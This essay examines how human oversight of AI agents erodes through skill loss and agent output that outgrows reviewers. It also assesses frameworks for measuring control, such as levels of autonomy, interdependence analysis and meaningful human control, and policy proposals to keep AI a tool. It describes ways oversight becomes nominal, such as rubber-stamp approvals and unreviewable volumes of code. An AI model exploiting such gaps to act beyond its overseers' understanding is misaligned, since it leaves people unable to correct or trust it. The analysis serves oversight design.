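Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half could use a chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on average and didn't finish the tasks significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because the group without the assistant had run into more errors and had to fix them.

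Screen recordings showed six ways of using the assistant, three of which went with much better scores.

| What they did with the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39 percent |
| Asked a question or two, then let it take over the writing | 4 | 35 percent |
| Had it repeatedly check and fix their code | 4 | 24 percent |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65 percent |
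| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68 percent |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 86 percent |

The people in the first and last rows divided the work with the assistant in nearly the same way. It wrote the code and they put it into their program, so both groups would be at the same level on an automation scale. But only one group asked questions afterwards, and the two groups' scores were 47 points apart. The groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so those who asked questions may have been more curious or better prepared.

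In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small game similar to noughts and crosses, either with an agent that edits code directly or with a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. Students with the agent finished faster and produced more accurate code, but understood their own programs much less well. Within this group, those who accepted edits automatically tended to understand less. Novices with the agent also handed in code as accurate as the experts' but understood less of it, so a manager who looked only at the code couldn't have told the two groups apart.

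*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT (2026)* reports a similar pattern among 55 students. The 29 with AI scored higher on the coding tasks, but 12 of them couldn't recall a single line of the code they had submitted, compared with 1 of the 26 without it. Forgetting the exact wording of code matters little by itself, but the AI group also did worse on the rest of the retention quiz.

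Other studies are less discouraging. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 23 studies of programming and found no significant effect on learning. The estimated effect was slightly positive (0.14 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.47). An average near zero could mean that AI makes little difference, or that it helps some learners and harms others.

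The second explanation fits the trials that Fan reviews. In one, about 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics with GPT-4. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better in practice than those without AI, then 17 percent worse on an exam taken without AI. Others used the same model, instructed to give hints instead of solutions, and did even better in practice with no detectable loss on the exam. The researchers assigned students to each version at random, so this trial gives better evidence that an assistant's design matters than the six patterns do. In another trial, with 211 participants, access to an assistant raised scores on a later unaided test, and most of the gain remained after a week.

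### Is it enough to know the goal and check the result?

One could reply that a programmer who no longer understands each line has lost a skill that steering doesn't require. A client can direct an architect without being able to calculate the load on a beam, as long as the client knows what the building is for and can tell whether it meets that need.

Anthropic's study of about 400,000 coding sessions gives this reply some support. An AI model judged from each transcript whether the user had succeeded, and the strictest measure also required hard evidence, such as passing tests. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations succeeded by this measure 34 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for everyone else. On a looser measure that counted partial success, the figures were 89 and 88 percent.

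Knowledge of the subject made more difference than a coding background. Users the model rated as novices at their task met the strict standard in 15 percent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 percent for those it rated intermediate or higher. The accountant in Anthropic's example has never used Python but is clearly steering the work, because they know exactly which rules a script must enforce when it reconciles the books and notice the one case it gets wrong at the end of the month.

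The figures are weaker evidence about steering than they seem. The model rated expertise and success from the same transcripts, so a user who caught a mistake might have scored higher on both. A user's statement that the result was right could count as evidence of success, but a user who can't read code might say that about a program that only looks right. The study also had no way to measure whether anyone went on to use the code or whether it later failed.

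The reply works best when a bad result is easy to recognise. A missed growth in a colonoscopy is hard to recognise, because the report will read "no growths found" whether the bowel is healthy or the doctor missed something. Checking means looking again with the same skill that may have faded. Similarly, the accountant's script could produce correct totals while leaving the payroll file open to anyone on the internet.

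Results can also come too late. The bank may not find out that a loan was bad until the borrower stops paying two years later, and by then the officer has approved 2,000 more proposals.

Sometimes an agent's choice of method determines the result, as it largely did in Anthropic's coin-flip experiment. The analysts knew the question and saw the answer, but someone who can't judge the method can't tell that a different, equally reasonable one would have led to the opposite recommendation.

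A person may need little knowledge of a task until something goes wrong, and then need a lot. When sessions in Anthropic's study ran into trouble, those with novice users met the strict standard of success 4 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for experts. Novices also gave up without any code in 19 percent of these sessions, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else.

Even knowledge of goals and results has to be learned. The accountant probably knows about the awkward month-end case from years of closing the books by hand. A successor who has only run the script might not know to look for it. The reply is therefore strongest for the first generation to direct agents, because they learned the work before handing it over.

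### When the work outgrows the person

A person whose skills are intact can also become unable to judge the system's proposals, because its work has become too large or too difficult to follow.

Suppose an engineer can carefully review 400 lines of code a day. In the first year, a coding agent writes 400 lines a day and the engineer reviews all of them. By the fifth year, it writes 8,000 a day. The engineer is just as capable and still approves every change, but can carefully review only 5 percent of the code. The level of automation hasn't changed, because the agent still needs approval to proceed.

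Harder decisions can have the same effect even if there are no more of them. If the bank's system begins to weigh thousands of payments between an applicant and its suppliers, the loan officer may be unable to tell whether a proposal is sound, however good they are at reading accounts. The system's mistakes may also become rarer and subtler as developers fix the obvious ones.

There is less evidence about this than about lost skill, and most of it is indirect. Anthropic estimated what the work in each session would cost on a freelance marketplace, and found that the average rose by 27 percent between October 2025 and April 2026. In typical sessions, each message from an expert user set off 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with about 5 actions and 600 words for a novice. The users best able to follow the agent's work therefore also have the most of it to follow. Anthropic adds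 that the sessions may be "too long and complex" for human labels to be a reliable check on its AI classifiers. Busy users are unlikely to understand the sessions better than labelers, whose only task is to read the transcripts.

A person who can't judge a system's work may also reject good proposals. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those without it 74 percent, but the model alone scored 92 percent. The doctors hadn't lost any skill, yet they must have turned down many of the model's better answers or never obtained them. This was one trial with a model that is now old, and some of the doctors may just not have known how to use it.

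Practice, which Casner and colleagues recommend for pilots' navigation skills, might restore the loan officer's old skill, but it wouldn't let the engineer read 8,000 lines a day. The agent would have to write less code, or write it in a form that a person can check, such as small changes that each come with a test the engineer understands.

The two problems also need different measurements. A person can judge all of the system's proposals only while their skill is enough for the hardest of them. Over the years, the person's skill may fall, the proposals may get harder, or both. If the bank planted the same 20 errors in the officer's work every year, it would notice a decline in the officer's skill. But an officer who kept up their skills could catch 16 of the 20 every year while missing nearly all of the system's new mistakes, because the planted errors would still be the kind the system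 made in its first year.

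## Would another kind of framework find the point?

The loan officer and the engineer lost most of their influence without any change in the level of automation. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have argued for years about whether levels are worth keeping. The debate is mostly about whether levels help designers, but some of the proposed replacements also describe the person in ways that levels don't.

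### The case for dropping levels

In 2012, the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* advised the US Department of Defense to stop using levels of autonomy. The board, which gives the department independent advice, had seen the armed services spend time and money on competing definitions. Many programmes had also treated Sheridan's levels as a roadmap, expecting each new vehicle to reach a higher level than the last. According to the board, Sheridan meant the levels only as a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine are interacting at a given moment in a mission.

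A drone might fly between waypoints by itself while a person points its camera and a computer suggests which images to look at. It is then at several levels of automation at once, and the mixture changes when it lands. The board thought that programmes aiming for a single level built the functions needed for that level and neglected the collaboration between the operator and the computer. The resulting systems were brittle and needed extra staff when something unexpected happened.

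The board proposed looking at each design in three ways. The first is who in the chain of command the automation helps, from the vehicle's operator to the mission commander. The second is how work moves between people and computers during a mission. The third is what an improvement in one place makes worse elsewhere. For example, software that finds the best plan for expected conditions may adapt badly to surprises.

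This is useful advice for designers, but the board wasn't trying to find where autonomy begins. It thought the military used too little autonomy, partly because the levels added to commanders' fears of uncontrolled machines. The board told commanders that no system is fully autonomous, any more than a soldier is, because people supervise every system to some degree. That may be true of the roles people are assigned, but if supervision counts no matter how little the supervisor understands, no system could ever have effective autonomy.

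Johnson, Bradshaw and Feltovich raised a deeper objection in *Tomorrow's Human–Machine Design Tools* (2017). Levels describe how to divide work, but dividing it differently also changes what everyone needs to know. If a navigation system takes over choosing the route, the driver no longer needs a map, but may need to know why the car has just left the motorway. Johnson and colleagues think designers should start from this interdependence, or how each party relies on the other, and then decide who does what.

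Chris Miller, who researches delegating tasks to automation, objects to the levels themselves. In *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, Miller describes a level as a label for a range of roughly similar relationships between people and automation. Two systems that act only on approval would both be at level 5 on the Sheridan–Verplank scale, even if one lets the person ask why it rejected the alternatives and the other accepts only "yes" or "no". *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods* (Kaber, 2019) summarizes Miller's 2018 argument that dividing a complex relationship into levels can reveal some causes of good and bad performance but loses details that designers need.

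Steps also hide gradual change. A hospital that recorded only "fever" or "no fever" wouldn't notice a patient's temperature rising until it reached the fever threshold. But finer steps wouldn't have helped with the loan officer, because the bank's system had exactly the same authority in both years. The scale would have needed to measure something about the officer.

### The case for keeping them

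Mica Endsley and David Kaber both defended levels in 2018. Endsley ran some of the main experiments on the out-of-the-loop problem, and Kaber worked on one of them. They argue that levels give the vague word "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning and let researchers compare how different arrangements affect people. Levels can also change during a task, so a drone that moves between them isn't a counterexample. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) summarises their replies to the critics and broadly accepts them, although Endsley chaired the committee that wrote it.

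The best argument for levels frameworks is that designers can't avoid deciding what a system may do without approval. Anyone who builds a coding agent has to decide whether it asks before deleting a file, even if they don't call the answer a level.

The critics can accept this and still doubt that levels predict much. If each function has its own level, and that level can change with each phase of flight, a drone with 12 functions and 5 phases needs 60 levels to describe it. Jamieson and Skraaning warn that this approach leads towards describing unique situations, without general predictions that designers can use.

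Kaber took a middle position. In the paper that opened the 2018 debate, according to EE World Online, Kaber acknowledged several criticisms of levels, including that they don't identify who is responsible for outcomes. Kaber wanted to repair levels by adding detailed descriptions of how each one affects performance, workload and situation awareness. As an example, Kaber rewrote the driving levels so that a person at Level 3 would do more navigating and monitoring than SAE expects.

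According to Jamieson and Skraaning, Kaber admitted that the experimental results were inconsistent but still considered levels handy and the best that human factors researchers had to offer. They replied that a model which predicts poorly isn't handy, and that having nothing better is a bad reason to keep it. They also doubted that anyone would ever collect enough data on human performance to fill in the finer descriptions. At a 2014 workshop on automating oil drilling, a software architect whose group had discussed levels at five or six meetings asked whether anyone present found them useful, and nobody said yes.

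One workshop is weak evidence, and SAE's levels have been much more successful. But they have succeeded as a shared vocabulary, which doesn't show that levels predict what happens to people.

The two sides were closer in practice than this makes them sound. In Endsley's *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction* (2018), the level of automation is only one of several choices that affect oversight. Others include how specific a person's instructions have to be, how wide a range of conditions the system can handle, and whether its display shows what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. A year after the debate, Kaber recommended using levels to sketch a new system and the method from Johnson and colleagues to refine prototypes.

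Sheridan doubted that either side would make a science of dividing work between people and automation, and wrote that in large systems it would remain mostly a matter of "experience, art, and iterative trial and error".

Even a successful defence of levels as a design aid wouldn't help with the loan officer, whose level never changed.

### An engineer who approves plans

Suppose an engineer maintains an online shop's payment system with a coding agent. The agent proposes a plan, such as offering refunds in instalments, and waits for approval. It then writes, tests and releases the code. The engineer can reject a plan, stop the agent or undo a release.

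In the first year, the engineer knows the code well and often spots plans that would charge some customers twice. By the fifth year, the agent has rewritten nearly everything. The engineer still reads every plan and understands its purpose, but can't tell what it would do to the code. The agent's permissions haven't changed, and the payment system works well.

The three best-known alternatives to levels would treat this engineer quite differently.

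### Two axes instead of one

*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, by the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, puts automation and human control on separate axes, so a system can be high on both. A surgical robot, for example, automates a great deal but lets the surgeon make more precise cuts. People who use lifts and cameras also rely heavily on automation but think of themselves as operating the device.

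| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| High human control | Riding a bicycle, playing the piano | Creative and complex work with powerful tools |
| Low human control | Clocks, mousetraps, land mines | Airbags, pacemakers, anti-lock brakes |

Shneiderman usually recommends the top right, but airbags belong at the bottom right because they have to go off faster than anyone could decide. People may want to stay at the top left when the point of an activity is to become good at it. The extremes can also be dangerous. For example, too much human control lets a drunk driver start a car, and a breathalyser connected to the ignition would prevent this.

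The example of too much automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner whose automatic control system contributed to two deadly crashes. The system relied on a single sensor, the manual didn't describe it, and pilots weren't trained to override it. If Boeing had told the pilots about the system and trained them, they would have had more control over the same automation. So the vertical axis has to depend on what people know as well as which controls they have.

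The shop's agent is just as automated in the fifth year as in the first, but its position on the human control axis depends on how control is measured. Counting the engineer's controls would give the same three in both years and put the system at the top right, where Shneiderman expects reliable, safe and trustworthy designs. If control means how much the engineer's judgement affects the code, the system would move straight down, towards the airbags. That position would suit it badly, because the engineer has plenty of time to think and the work is complex.

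The two axes can therefore represent the engineer's loss of control, which a single scale from human to machine can't. But the framework has no unit for human control and no procedure for measuring it, so someone would have to discover the loss another way before plotting it.

### Can each side observe, predict and direct the other?

Johnson and colleagues ask three questions about any people and machines that work together. Can each side observe what matters about the other's state and progress? Can each predict the other's actions well enough to rely on them? Can each direct the other, for example with an order, a warning or a suggestion?

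In interdependence analysis, the designer first splits the work into small parts and lists the abilities each part requires. The designer then picks a person or machine to perform each part and rates whether the others could support it. Their help may be required, make the result more reliable, only make the work more efficient, or be impossible. The ratings show where people and machines depend on each other, and so what they need to observe, predict and direct.

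If the agent performs all the work on the shop's payment system, an analysis of the engineer's support might look like this.

| Part of the work | Engineer's help in the first year | Engineer's help in the fifth year |
|---|---|---|
| Decide what a change should achieve | Required | Required |
| Choose how to change the code | Makes it more reliable | Impossible |
| Check that the code matches the plan | Makes it more reliable | Impossible |
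| Notice that a release has gone wrong | Makes it more reliable | Makes it more reliable |

The table shows that the engineer can still set the goals and notice when angry customers call, but has lost all influence over everything in between. According to Kaber, Neelam Naikar made a related criticism in the 2018 debate, that levels record who does each task but not who *can* do it. The two columns of ratings differ only because of what the engineer can do.

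The three questions help explain the change. The agent keeps a full log, so in a sense the engineer can observe everything, but only someone who could follow the code would learn much from the log. The engineer can no longer predict what the agent will do when a test fails, and can direct the agent's goals but not its methods. The questions also apply in the other direction. The agent can observe that the engineer clicked "approve" but not whether the engineer understood. If the engineer approved a ten-page plan after four seconds, an agent that noticed could split the plan into smaller parts.

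Shneiderman rejects the idea behind this method, insisting that computers are not teammates or "co-active partners" and should simply support people. This objection may matter a lot for how designers present a product, but much less for detecting the engineer's problem, because we can ask whether an engineer can predict a piece of software without treating the software as a colleague.

Endsley's requirements for a good display are also close to the first two questions. But the National Academies caution that a more transparent system helps only once people are paying attention to it. A designer could honestly rate the agent as observable and predictable even though the engineer hasn't opened the log for a year.

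The method's results also depend on when someone uses it. A designer who filled in the table before the agent's release would have recorded only the first year's ratings. Those ratings would be correct at first but would later become wrong, even if the design never changed.

### Tracking and tracing

Many people in debates about autonomous weapons agreed that humans should have "meaningful human control" without agreeing on what it was. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for such control, adapted from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will. In that theory, people control an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and is their own.

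The first condition, tracking, requires a system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. The shop has a good reason not to charge anyone twice. If a bank's reply is delayed, code that tracks this reason will check whether the first payment went through before trying again.

The second condition is tracing. What the system does must be traceable to at least one of its designers or users who understands its capabilities and possible effects. That person must also understand that others may hold them responsible for those effects.

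Neither condition requires a person to press a button. A soldier who presses a button to fire whenever a screen turns red has little meaningful control. A well-designed system could satisfy both conditions without anybody approving each step. The theory therefore fits the idea of a human-steered tool well, since that idea also depends on informed decisions rather than on a particular arrangement.

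The shop's agent might do as well on tracking in the fifth year as in the first, or better, because a more capable agent may respect more of the shop's reasons, including some that the engineer forgot to mention. But although the engineer knows who will get the blame if payments fail, they no longer understand what the agent's plans will do. If nobody else understands the plans either, the tracing condition fails.

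The shop could reply that somebody else has the required understanding. That is a good reply if a colleague still knows the code. But the shop might point to the agent's developers, who know a great deal about the agent and have never seen the payment system. The condition doesn't specify how much the person has to understand, so the shop could defend almost any answer.

Of the three frameworks, this one explains most clearly what has gone wrong, because it distinguishes a system that does what people want from one that people steer. In the fifth year, the shop's payment system may be excellent even though nobody is steering it.

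The best reason to require tracing, even when a system reliably responds to people's reasons, is that tracking can stop. A new model may treat the shop's instructions differently, or the law on refunds may change without anyone telling the agent. Unless someone understands the system, the shop may learn of the problem only from its customers.

### Attempts to measure human control

Researchers have since tried to turn meaningful human control into something engineers can use. *Meaningful human control: actionable properties for AI system development* (Cavalcante Siebert et al., 2022) lists four properties a system should have. One is that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. The engineer in the fifth year has the responsibility and the authority but not the ability. Developers can look for these properties, but they don't include a score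 below which control stops being meaningful.

Calvert, Heikoop and colleagues went further in 2020 by making a scoring table for automated driving. It covers how far a person is involved in controlling the vehicle, and how well they understand the system and their responsibility for it. Assessors can compare the scores, though these rest on their own judgement.

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) follows the flow of information between a person and a machine and calculates the person's share. Let *Z* be the outcome and *Y* everything the machine contributes. Let *H*(*Z*) be the entropy of the outcome, which measures how uncertain it is, and *H*(*Z* | *Y*) the uncertainty that remains once the machine's contribution is known. The person's share of responsibility is then

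*H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*).

If the machine's recommendation always determines the outcome, no uncertainty remains and the person's share is 0. If knowing the recommendation doesn't help predict the outcome, the share is 1. Under this model, a person's share can be small even when they have been given major functions, so their actual role can differ from their assigned one.

In Anthropic's coin-flip experiment, analysts chose the agent's randomly assigned option 86 percent of the time. If they had no overall preference for either option, *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit and *H*(*Z* | *Y*) is about 0.58 bits, so the formula gives the analysts a 58 percent share. The simpler model used earlier attributed 72 percent of the decisions to the agent, which leaves the analysts 28 percent. A company that wanted people to determine at least half of its decisions would pass by the first measure and fail by the second.

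The formula also measures influence regardless of whether it is informed. Suppose the engineer rolled a die for every plan and rejected the plan whenever the die came up six. Nothing about the plans would predict which ones the engineer rejected, so the engineer's share would be 1, the highest possible.

### What a test would have to measure

Each framework could become part of a test if somebody tried out its claims instead of rating them. The shop could do this on a copy of its payment system, where mistakes are harmless.

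| Question | Trial | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Can the engineer observe the agent? | Make the agent drop part of an approved plan | How often and how soon the engineer notices |
| Can the engineer predict it? | Before the agent starts, ask what its plan will do to late or failed payments | Share of correct predictions |
| Can the engineer direct it? | Ask the engineer to make it use a different method | Share of attempts with the intended result |
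| Does it track the shop's reasons? | Give it pairs of tasks that differ in one reason, such as a ban on storing card numbers | Share of pairs in which the code changes as it should |
| Does anyone satisfy tracing? | Ask the people responsible what the system can't do, then check | Share of correct answers |

Results on the first three questions could also supply the unit that Shneiderman's vertical axis lacks.

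The prediction trial has an advantage over planting errors because a prediction about the agent's current work can turn out wrong in ways nobody had thought of. But the questions have to be about consequences, not steps. A weak chess player can't predict a grandmaster's next move but can confidently predict who will win. Similarly, an engineer may know what a plan will achieve without knowing how.

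A test of one engineer could still measure control in the wrong place. Tsamados (2024) argues in *Human control of AI systems* that control comes from many people and machines acting together, not only from a human supervisor. At a larger company, a tester might catch a bad plan that the engineer misses. The trials would then have to cover the whole group and count a bad plan as caught if anyone stopped it. But if another AI system stopped the plan, that would show that the company is safer, not that people are in control.

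The shop would also have to repeat the trials every few months and after each new model to see whether the engineer's understanding was falling behind. Kaber describes a paradox in driving, where people lose their skill at handling moderately difficult hazards faster than engineers can automate the task. For a while, neither the driver nor the car can deal with those hazards. A single test of the driver couldn't reveal this, because it depends on how quickly the driver's skill fades and how quickly the automation improves.

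Repeated testing may change its own results, since an engineer who expects trials will probably read plans more carefully. The trials then measure everyday attention less accurately, but the extra care might be good for the shop. The National Academies cite research in which periods of manual work helped people keep their skills, and regular trials could have a similar effect.

### Is the threshold a discovery or a choice?

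Suppose the shop plants 20 bad plans a year, each typical of the agent's mistakes at the time. The engineer rejects 16 in the first year, then 13, 10, 6 and 3. If the shop requires the engineer to reject at least half, the engineer passes in the third year and fails in the fourth. If it requires a quarter, the engineer first fails in the fifth. There is no sudden drop in the results that would favour either rule.

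Tests that use planted bad plans are also imprecise. If an engineer rejects 10 of 20 planted bad plans, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rejection rate runs from about 27 to 73 percent. The shop could narrow that range by planting more bad plans, but then the engineer would spend much of the year reviewing fake plans.

The definition of effective autonomy clearly supplies only one threshold, zero, where the engineer's judgement makes no difference. That is too low to be useful, because an engineer who stops one bad plan in a hundred is above zero but hardly steering. Tests can't establish zero either, since an engineer who misses all 20 bad plans planted in a test might still have a true rate of stopping bad plans of up to about 14 percent.

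The objection that any threshold would be a choice seems right, but a choice can have good reasons behind it. Driving gets gradually worse as people drink more, and countries set different legal limits, yet few people conclude that a limit is pointless or that any number would do.

The shop could base its choice on costs. Suppose the agent really proposes 20 bad plans a year, each costing $5,000 if it gets through, and that for $40,000 a year the shop could slow the agent down and retrain the engineer, which would bring the engineer back to rejecting 80 percent. If the engineer currently rejects a share *r*, the shop would save

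(0.8 − *r*) × 20 × $5,000.

This is more than $40,000 whenever *r* is below 40 percent, so the shop should act in the fourth year, when the engineer rejects 30 percent. If each bad plan cost $50,000 instead, the threshold would be 76 percent, and the shop should act in the second year. It should act earlier only because the stakes are higher, since the engineer's understanding in any given year is the same in both cases.

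In this calculation, the engineer's judgement has value only for the losses it prevents. Someone who thinks people should stay in control even while everything is going well would want a higher threshold, and no trial with the engineer could show that this view is wrong.

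## Can a rule to keep AI a tool be written in levels?

Some people want a rule that keeps humans in control of AI, even where it works well without them. Such a rule must distinguish the systems it permits from those it forbids, and levels of autonomy seem to offer a way to do that.

### From "tool AI" to three properties

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an early case for building AI as a tool in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a group that studied the dangers of advanced AI. The forum post *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints the argument. His example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the driver to use or ignore. An agent would make the same calculation and then act on the result. Karnofsky thought programmers could usually leave out the instruction to act, even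 in an AI as broadly capable as a person. People could then inspect the AI's reasoning before anything happened.

A tool of this kind never rises above level 4 on the Sheridan–Verplank scale, since a person always carries out the action. But Karnofsky allowed for exceptions in which a tool might gradually collect more of its own data, as programmers removed particular steps of human review that had proved reliable. This is sensible engineering, but the same reasoning could justify removing almost any step that had gone well for a while.

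Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposed a different line in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. In the chapter "Engineering the future", he argues that the greatest danger comes from combining high autonomy, high generality (a wide range of tasks) and high intelligence (skill at those tasks). An auction bidding bot has autonomy but little generality or intelligence. AlphaGo is extremely skilled, but only at the board game Go. In his view, systems with two of the properties need careful management, and nobody should build a system with all three until its developers can guarantee that it is safe.

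Aguirre therefore doesn't cap autonomy alone, and would allow a self-driving car to be highly autonomous because its task is narrow. Aguirre also counts a system as strongly autonomous if someone could easily make it work without much oversight. That would include the capable research assistant that a university could move from level 1 to level 5 by changing a few settings.

The remaining AI must be under "meaningful human control", which for Aguirre has two parts. People must be centrally involved and keep the key decisions. When a system acts alone, its developers must guarantee limits on what it can do, state the probability of failure, and justify that number.

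### Would competition turn tools into agents?

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that a world of tools would be unstable, because whoever used agents would outcompete whoever didn't. Part of the argument is about speed. If a person accounts for a share *h* of the time a job takes, and the machine's part becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

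1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*).

If a human overseer causes a fraction *h* of a system's delay, improving the software can make the system at most 1/*h* times as fast. In a trading system where the overseer causes half the delay, for example, no improvement to the software can more than double the speed.

Suppose a lender's agent spends 20 minutes collecting a personal loan applicant's records and drafting a decision, and an employee then spends 5 minutes reading the draft before approving or rejecting it. Removing the employee would save 20 percent of the time. If the agent becomes ten times faster, its part takes 2 minutes, and removing the employee would save 71 percent. The incentive to remove the employee therefore grows as the agent gets faster. But the lender could save nearly as much time by having the employee approve each draft in five seconds, which wouldn't change the system's level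 of automation.

Accuracy can create the same pressure. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later, players mostly picked among the computer's suggestions. By about 2007, according to Gwern, players increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square.

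Gwern also thinks agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which data to learn from and how long to think about a problem, and it can always behave like a tool when acting wouldn't help. So the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when not to act. This gives companies a reason to want agents, but better performance isn't evidence that agents are safe.

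Events since then have mostly supported Gwern's view. In early 2025, *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* noted that technology companies had refrained from releasing agents that could buy things on their own, because such an agent could drain a bank account. By the end of 2026, Google's assistant was making purchases within a spending cap, and Claude Code started in auto mode by default.

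*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that developers can't keep an AI a docile tool just by wanting to, because AIs trained to be more effective tend to behave more like agents. If so, a developer who sets an agent's level has less control over its autonomy than the level indicates.

Proponents of tools have two main replies. Karnofsky accepted that somebody might launch an agent to gain power, but saw this as a reason for security measures to stop them. Aguirre would change the incentives by law, making developers of systems that combine all three properties liable for any harm, even without proof of fault, while makers of narrower, weaker or more passive systems would face ordinary liability. Keep the Future Human admits that waiting has "a real cost", such as slower progress on curing diseases, but argues that people can still collect the benefits later and may lose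 everything by rushing.

These replies answer the objection only if the rule binds competitors too. A lender that keeps its employee while rivals drop theirs will lose business, but a law requiring every lender to keep one gives none of them an advantage. Lenders would still compete over how quickly their employees click.

Gwern's other criticism applies even without competition. Many drivers follow whatever directions Google Maps gives, so the software changes the traffic even though it doesn't steer the cars. Google Maps, Karnofsky's own example of a tool, can therefore have effective autonomy over a driver's route.

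### Banning the top level

The simplest rule written in levels is a ban on the highest level. Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face propose such a ban in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, using a scale based on what a model controls in a program.

| Level | What the model does | What people still control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Produces output that doesn't affect what the program does next | Everything |
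| Router | Chooses between paths in the program | How each function works |
| Tool call | Chooses a function and its inputs | What the functions do |
| Multi-step agent | Chooses each next step and when to stop | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | Writes new code and runs it | Nothing |

Mitchell and colleagues considered how rising autonomy affects 14 values, including privacy, safety and accuracy. Security gives the clearest reason to stop before the top level. At the four lower levels, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. At the top level, an agent writes its own code and could cause a breach that no developer foresaw.

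They conclude that full autonomy has no clear benefit and many foreseeable harms. The claim of no clear benefit is hard to reconcile with their own analysis, in which agents can become more helpful and efficient as autonomy rises. Their evidence comes from earlier research, product descriptions and news reports, so it doesn't measure how much harm agents do at each level.

Their historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when US computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people checked the report against other warning systems and found the error. This is a strong argument for human judgement, but that judgement relied on independent evidence. An officer with only the faulty screen could have had the same role on any automation scale but been much less able to catch the error.

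The ban is also unclear, because the paper's table and text describe the top level differently. The table puts any agent that writes and runs code there, while the text describes code "beyond predefined constraints". Read literally, the table would forbid ordinary coding agents, including those whose users approve every command, and most of the applications that Cihon and colleagues graded. The text would permit a coding agent confined to a sealed test environment, but what the ban covers would then depend on how tight the constraints have to be.

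Zheng and colleagues wanted their levels for ExxonMobil to describe visible behaviour and decision-making authority, because definitions tied to technical details go out of date. A ban on agents that write code has this weakness, since writing code is now one of the most common things agents do.

The lender's agent is a multi-step agent, which chooses its next step from functions that developers wrote, such as fetching a credit record or drafting a letter. Suppose the employee reads every draft in the first year and none in the second. The ban permits the system in both years because its levels describe only the program and not the person using it.

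### Certificates that cap the level

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng and colleagues propose that outside bodies issue autonomy certificates, which cap an agent's level. The issuer could be a government agency, a nonprofit or a company.

The developer gives the issuer a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence and arguments that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The issuer then runs private tests and grants a certificate for that level if the results support the case. Otherwise, it asks for a new version of the agent or the case. The certificate is stored with the agent's data, where other developers and agents can read it.

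Each certificate covers one set of technical specifications, such as the model, prompts and tools, in one operating environment. It lapses if either changes. A new tool that can alter a database would invalidate it, and so would a move from a document editor to a shared whiteboard. The developer then has to apply again, though the issuer could process minor updates quickly.

The lender's agent would probably get a level 4 certificate, since an employee approves each decision. The certificate would lapse if the developer switched to a slightly better model that behaved the same way. It would not lapse if the employee stopped reading the decisions before approving them, though that change matters far more to applicants.

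One could fix this by counting the user as part of the operating environment. But the developer holds the certificate, while the lender hires the employee and sets the workload. Developers may not want a certificate that a customer's staff could invalidate.

Feng and colleagues also suggest using these certificates to support a wider argument that a system is safe. For example, a developer might argue that a level 3 agent is safe in a high-stakes setting because it will consult its user before acting. The certificate could show that the agent consults its user, but the argument also depends on the user giving a considered answer.

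### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, refers to levels of autonomy but doesn't number them or explain how to measure them. It defines an AI system as one designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy". In the European Commission's *Article 14*, the Act requires human oversight to suit a system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use.

The rule applies to "high-risk" systems, which the Act identifies mainly by their use. According to the National Law Review, these uses include employment, education and credit assessment, so the rule would cover the lender's agent. The agent's provider, the company that develops it, must design it so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider must also enable that person to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a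 machine. The lender, as the "deployer", must choose overseers with the right competence, training and authority, and support them.

None of this applies to the lender yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the start date is 2 August 2028 (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives both dates). The amendment did not change the wording of *Article 14*.

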